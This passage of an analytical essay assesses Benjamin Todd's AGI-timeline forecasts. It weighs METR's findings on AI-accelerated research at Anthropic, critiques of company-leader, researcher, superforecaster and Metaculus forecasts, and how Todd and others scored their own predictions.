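Readers can't check much of this. METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, when a company has good reason to appear to be making rapid progress. However, METR took no payment and disclosed the redactions itself.

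Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the speed of progress takes about ten times as much work from researchers. Researchers improve the algorithms, while training compute grows at its own pace, so algorithmic progress must run about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra widened this range to 2 to 3 times to allow for doubt about AI's share. Algorithmic progress depends on both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the chips stay the same, labour must increase by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra raised this to about tenfold because ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

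On Cotra's estimate, Anthropic's researchers easily passed Todd's threshold of doubled productivity.

Karthik Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute used for experiments. Once Tadepalli accounts for the extra chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

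Even then, researchers roughly meet Todd's threshold. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is correct and AI is responsible for half of the acceleration, they are still getting about twice as much done, given the essay's growth rates for compute and algorithms and Cotra's assumption about labour and chips. They are clearly below the threshold only under METR's lowest estimate, 1.1.

Tadepalli's objection matters more for what happens next, because it supports Erdil's point about chips. In the model Tadepalli uses, ten times the labour with the same chips makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast, while ten times as much of both makes it ten times as fast. AI can relieve a shortage of researchers, but it can't quickly build chip factories or power plants. If chip production slows around 2030, progress at a company full of automated researchers would slow too, though from a much faster pace.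 The slowdown would be worse if, as Erdil suspects, labour and chips are even less interchangeable than in this model.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help settle the disagreement with Erdil. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers at the company saw "signs of life". For now, the speed-up still depends on the people AI is helping.

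## Whose forecasts deserve weight, and how Todd's compare

Todd is not an AI researcher, and he admits in the essay that a non-expert would like experts to settle the question. He thought no such experts existed, only groups with different drawbacks, and concluded that AGI by 2030 was within the range of expert opinion. Several commenters on the EA Forum thought he found drawbacks more readily in the groups that disagreed with him.

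### The heads of AI companies

The essay opened with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had all grown more confident over the winter. In January 2025 Amodei expected powerful AI within two to three years, and Hassabis said "probably three to five years". One commenter called this a weak opening because company heads need to impress investors, and compared it to asking tobacco executives whether tobacco is safe. Another noted that Elon Musk had said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away.

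Todd replied that asking the car industry how fast cars will be in five years seems reasonable. A reader answered that carmakers would exaggerate too, because it might win them subsidies. Todd said he would neither defer to the AI companies nor ignore them, that their views were most useful on specific capabilities two or three years ahead, and that his argument didn't rest on them. He is right about the argument, because none of its four premises depends on the quotations. But the essay was for newcomers, and it introduced them to the subject by quoting the people with the most to gain from short timelines.

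Commenters in the thread also argued over whether Amodei kept pushing his date back. One said that in 2023 Amodei had predicted something like AGI in two to three years, and that he was still predicting the same thing. Another reader looked up the statements and found that in 2023 Amodei was talking about a model that would seem like "a generally well educated human" in an hour's conversation, and in 2025 about a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". These are very different milestones, and AI reached the easier one roughly on time, so the two statements don't show that he pushed his date back.

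In his October 2026 review, Todd found that the people who had been too optimistic were mostly company leaders, and only slightly so. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Multiplying the timelines they gave in January 2025 by the same factor of one to three puts Amodei's date between 2027 and 2034 and Hassabis's between 2028 and 2040. This correction is based on forecasts of months and may not work for forecasts of years, but it suggests that a reader could discount the leaders' forecasts heavily and still find AGI by 2030 plausible.

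### AI researchers and superforecasters

The commenters preferred forecasts from AI researchers and superforecasters. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that AI would automate all human jobs by 2116. Superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2081.

Todd answered that the superforecasts dated from 2022, before ChatGPT. The same people had made very inaccurate forecasts of computing power, didn't seem to know much about AI, and had earned their reputation by forecasting near-term political events. The researchers had also given a 25% chance that AI would do all tasks better than a human by 2032. Todd couldn't see why automating all jobs should take so much longer, unless people insisted on human priests and artists, and he suspected that the researchers hadn't thought about it carefully. They had been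 too pessimistic before, and they weren't experts in forecasting.

Todd did not hold every group to the same standard. Company leaders, like AI researchers, aren't trained forecasters. He called the researchers' answers inconsistent but quoted the one that suited his case. In the essay, he also observed that the people who understand the technology best tend to have the shortest timelines, but he did not mention that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it. His companion article, *When do experts expect AGI to arrive?* (2025), was more even-handed. In it, he noted the company leaders' incentives and warned of selection bias in Samotsvety, a group of superforecasters with a special interest in AI who gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030.

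The essay compared the situation to a plane that 30% of experts think will explode. Passengers shouldn't conclude that it definitely won't. This is a good argument against putting the chance of AGI by 2030 below 10%, but it doesn't support Todd's estimate of 50%. Support for that figure has to come from the trends.

Todd's low opinion of the superforecasts has held up well. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the 2022 tournament, found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. But Todd can no longer say that the superforecasters' dates are old. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the institute asked its panel in April and May of that year when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming it happens this century.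 The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

Both groups still expect AI to matter in the meantime. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 it will matter at least as much as agriculture did, and the superforecasters gave about 32%.

### The offer to bet

The commenter who offered to bet up to $10,000 against short timelines anticipated the usual objection that winnings may be worthless if AGI soon brings catastrophe or abundance. They thought only someone certain of such an outcome could refuse on those grounds, and compared that attitude to untestable religious beliefs. Someone who expects AGI soon might prefer a bank loan on better terms, but the commenter said such a person should borrow until it stops being worthwhile and then take the bet as well.

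Todd answered that his investments already exposed him to this risk. That is a sensible reason not to take on more of it, but investments are a poor substitute for a bet. AI shares can rise sharply because AI sells well, even if AGI is decades away, and nobody else can check how his investments turn out. By the commenters' own standard, the investments also give Todd a financial interest in the subject, though an essay for newcomers would hardly affect share prices.

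### The Metaculus question

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts on questions that have written criteria. The essay reported that the site's average estimate for AGI had fallen in four years from 50 years away to five, and added that there were "problems with the definition used".

A commenter had raised those problems in response to a post about 80,000 Hours' new strategy. To meet the criteria, an AI must pass some tests of coding and general knowledge, imitate a person, and assemble a complicated model car. It doesn't have to work on anything for days or weeks, or learn a new task as fast as a person would, so it could pass without being able to replace an ordinary office worker. 80,000 Hours agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy" and said it had included the forecast mainly to show how far opinion had moved. Internally, it used a definition from Google DeepMind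 researchers, under which AGI performs at least as well as half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. When asked for a better forecast to cite, the commenter didn't know of one.

The criteria could also make the date too late, since an AI that did every office job but couldn't build the car would fail them. The defence about movement has merit, because a flawed definition that stays the same can't explain why the estimate fell by 45 years. But it only works for someone who accepts movement in both directions. According to Wiblin, the Metaculus date went from July 2031 at the start of 2025 to November 2033 by January 2026. Anyone who treated the earlier fall as evidence for short timelines should have treated this rise as evidence against them. The rise came just before progress sped up.

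Another commenter wanted people to stop citing Metaculus because its users can't win money there. That standard would rule out nearly every forecast in this debate, including the superforecasters'.

### The forecasts side by side

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, holds the shortest timelines here. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", defined as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly at Epoch AI, hold the longest. They appeared in 2025 on a podcast episode called *AGI is still 30 years away*, speaking for themselves rather than for Epoch AI. Erdil had debated whether AGI was three years or three decades away with a colleague, Matthew Barnett, on Epoch AI's own podcast.

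| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | March 2025 | AI that contributes meaningfully to AI research | about 50% by around 2030 |
| Todd | October 2026 | AI better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks | above 50% by 2035 |
| Metaculus users | early 2025 | Tests of coding and knowledge, imitating a person, building a model car | July 2031 |
| Metaculus users | January 2026 | The same | November 2033 |
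| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2025 | AGI | about 30 years away |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI does all tasks better than a human | 25% by 2032, 50% by 2047 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI automates all human jobs | 50% by 2116 |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AGI | 25% by 2047, 50% by 2081 |
| Experts | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, if this happens by 2100 | median 2050 |
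| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | median 2047 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Most of these rows can't be compared directly. Todd's March 2025 figure is for AI that makes a research team twice as productive, which could happen years before a superhuman AI researcher. The Metaculus rows are comparable only with each other, because no other milestone requires AI to assemble a model car. The 2022 and 2023 rows are too old to count as current views.

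Different definitions don't fully explain why the forecasts differ. Lifland and colleagues think there is about an even chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is at least roughly as hard as beating 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation, which the median expert and superforecaster expect to take another two decades. Todd's latest forecast, for a somewhat easier milestone, falls between the two but much closer to the earlier one.

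Neither end of the range has a secure basis. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace. From this they estimated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their own model had implied a less than 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They moved their dates a long way on partly redacted evidence from one company. If Tadepalli is right about the extra chips, the true figure is lower than 1.7. The experts and superforecasters answered several months before METR published anything about Anthropic's pace, and their groups have a record of underestimating AI.

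### How Todd scored his own forecasts

In August 2025 Todd joined LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters. He made formal forecasts there, which he describes as rushed. In October 2026 he compared several of them with the results.

| Question | Todd's forecast | Other forecasters | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | mostly lower | 94% by September 2026 |
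| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% | lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | 6 hours | mostly 3 hours | passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 12% by 2027 | mostly 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

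By Todd's count, three of his forecasts fell within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He and most of the panel also correctly predicted that AI would not have had a large effect on GDP or employment by now.

The FrontierMath miss is odd because Todd's formal forecast for the end of 2026 was well below his own earlier trend line. His March 2025 essay had projected a score of "50% to saturated" for that date. Many readers had accused the essay of falling for hype, but on this question Todd would have been more accurate if he had followed its projection.

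Revenue is the only item on which Todd thinks he may have been too optimistic. To reach $225 billion, the companies would have to more than double their July total by the end of December, growing at a rate of roughly five- to sevenfold a year, though they grew even faster earlier in the year.

### The 7% forecast on mathematics

Todd also gave AI a 7% chance of solving a major open problem in mathematics by December 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off". He was probably answering a LEAP question from August and September 2025, which asked how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers prizes for solving these seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert answered 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

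Dan Mayland's forecasts here depend heavily on the question's rules. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute says so, which takes at least two years from publication. A "yes" by the end of 2027 therefore required someone to publish a solution by the end of 2025. For this reason, Mayland answered 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030.

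No such solution appeared in time, so the question will almost certainly resolve as "no", which will make 7% look slightly too high. But it was much too low as a view of what AI could do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, found with the company's AI, Claude. The communities behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, confirmed it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Todd judged his forecast by what AI could do rather than by how the question will resolve, which is a harsher and more informative test.

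Other people gave later dates. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 published AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

The LEAP forecasters had also disagreed about how far to trust a company chief. In January 2025 Hassabis had said that DeepMind was close to solving one of the seven, within "a year or year and a half", and later reports identified it as Navier–Stokes. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with high estimates treated his statement as strong evidence, while those with low ones mostly ignored or dismissed it. One forecaster quoted the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis's year and a half ended in July 2026, two months before a rival company announced its solution. His forecast was a much better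 guide than the Clay president's, even though he had an interest in the outcome and the president did not, but a single case can't show that this is usual.

### What the scoring can prove

Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded them himself. He was strict where he could have been lenient, but reviewing the forecasts early biases the results. In October 2026, it can already be clear that a forecast for the end of the year was too low, because a benchmark record or a time horizon doesn't go back down, but it can't yet be clear that one was too high. An early review will therefore find more underestimates than a final one. The forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were too far off for this to matter, but it could matter for revenue.

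Five forecasts are also a very small sample. LEAP asks its members for 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. If Todd's range runs from the 25th to the 75th, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see half of outcomes fall inside it, so three out of five is about what to expect. Both misses were large and in the same direction, which is stronger evidence of bias than the number of misses.

The AI Futures Project also graded its own predictions and found the opposite error. Its scenario *AI 2027* described companies automating AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and later raised this to about 75%. But in the scenario, the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning around $65 billion.

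Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is a broader check, covering 421 people who answered a survey by AI Digest. It is only partly independent, because Epoch AI wrote it with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The respondents were mostly junior people in AI who expected fast progress. Half thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

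Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were good. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, they expected 1.1, where 1 is the level of human experts, and the result was 1.13. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62%, against a result of 82%) and a little too high on SWE-bench Verified (88%, against a result of 80.9%). So Todd's headline that almost everyone underestimated AI doesn't fit this group's benchmark forecasts. Todd was more bullish than most of the LEAP panel, but readers of an AI newsletter had expected a higher FrontierMath score than he did, and a year sooner.

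Epoch AI also compared respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 with those who expected them later. The two groups predicted the benchmarks about equally well. Those with longer timelines did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. This seriously limits what Todd's scores can show. Erdil, for example, expects benchmark scores to rise quickly but still expects AGI to take decades, because he believes the tests reveal little about the work that remains. Results that beat every benchmark forecast on Todd's list wouldn't refute that position.

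Revenue is harder for such a person to dismiss, because customers pay for work rather than test scores. The survey's respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the gap came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI calculates that extrapolating two- to threefold annual growth from the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion.
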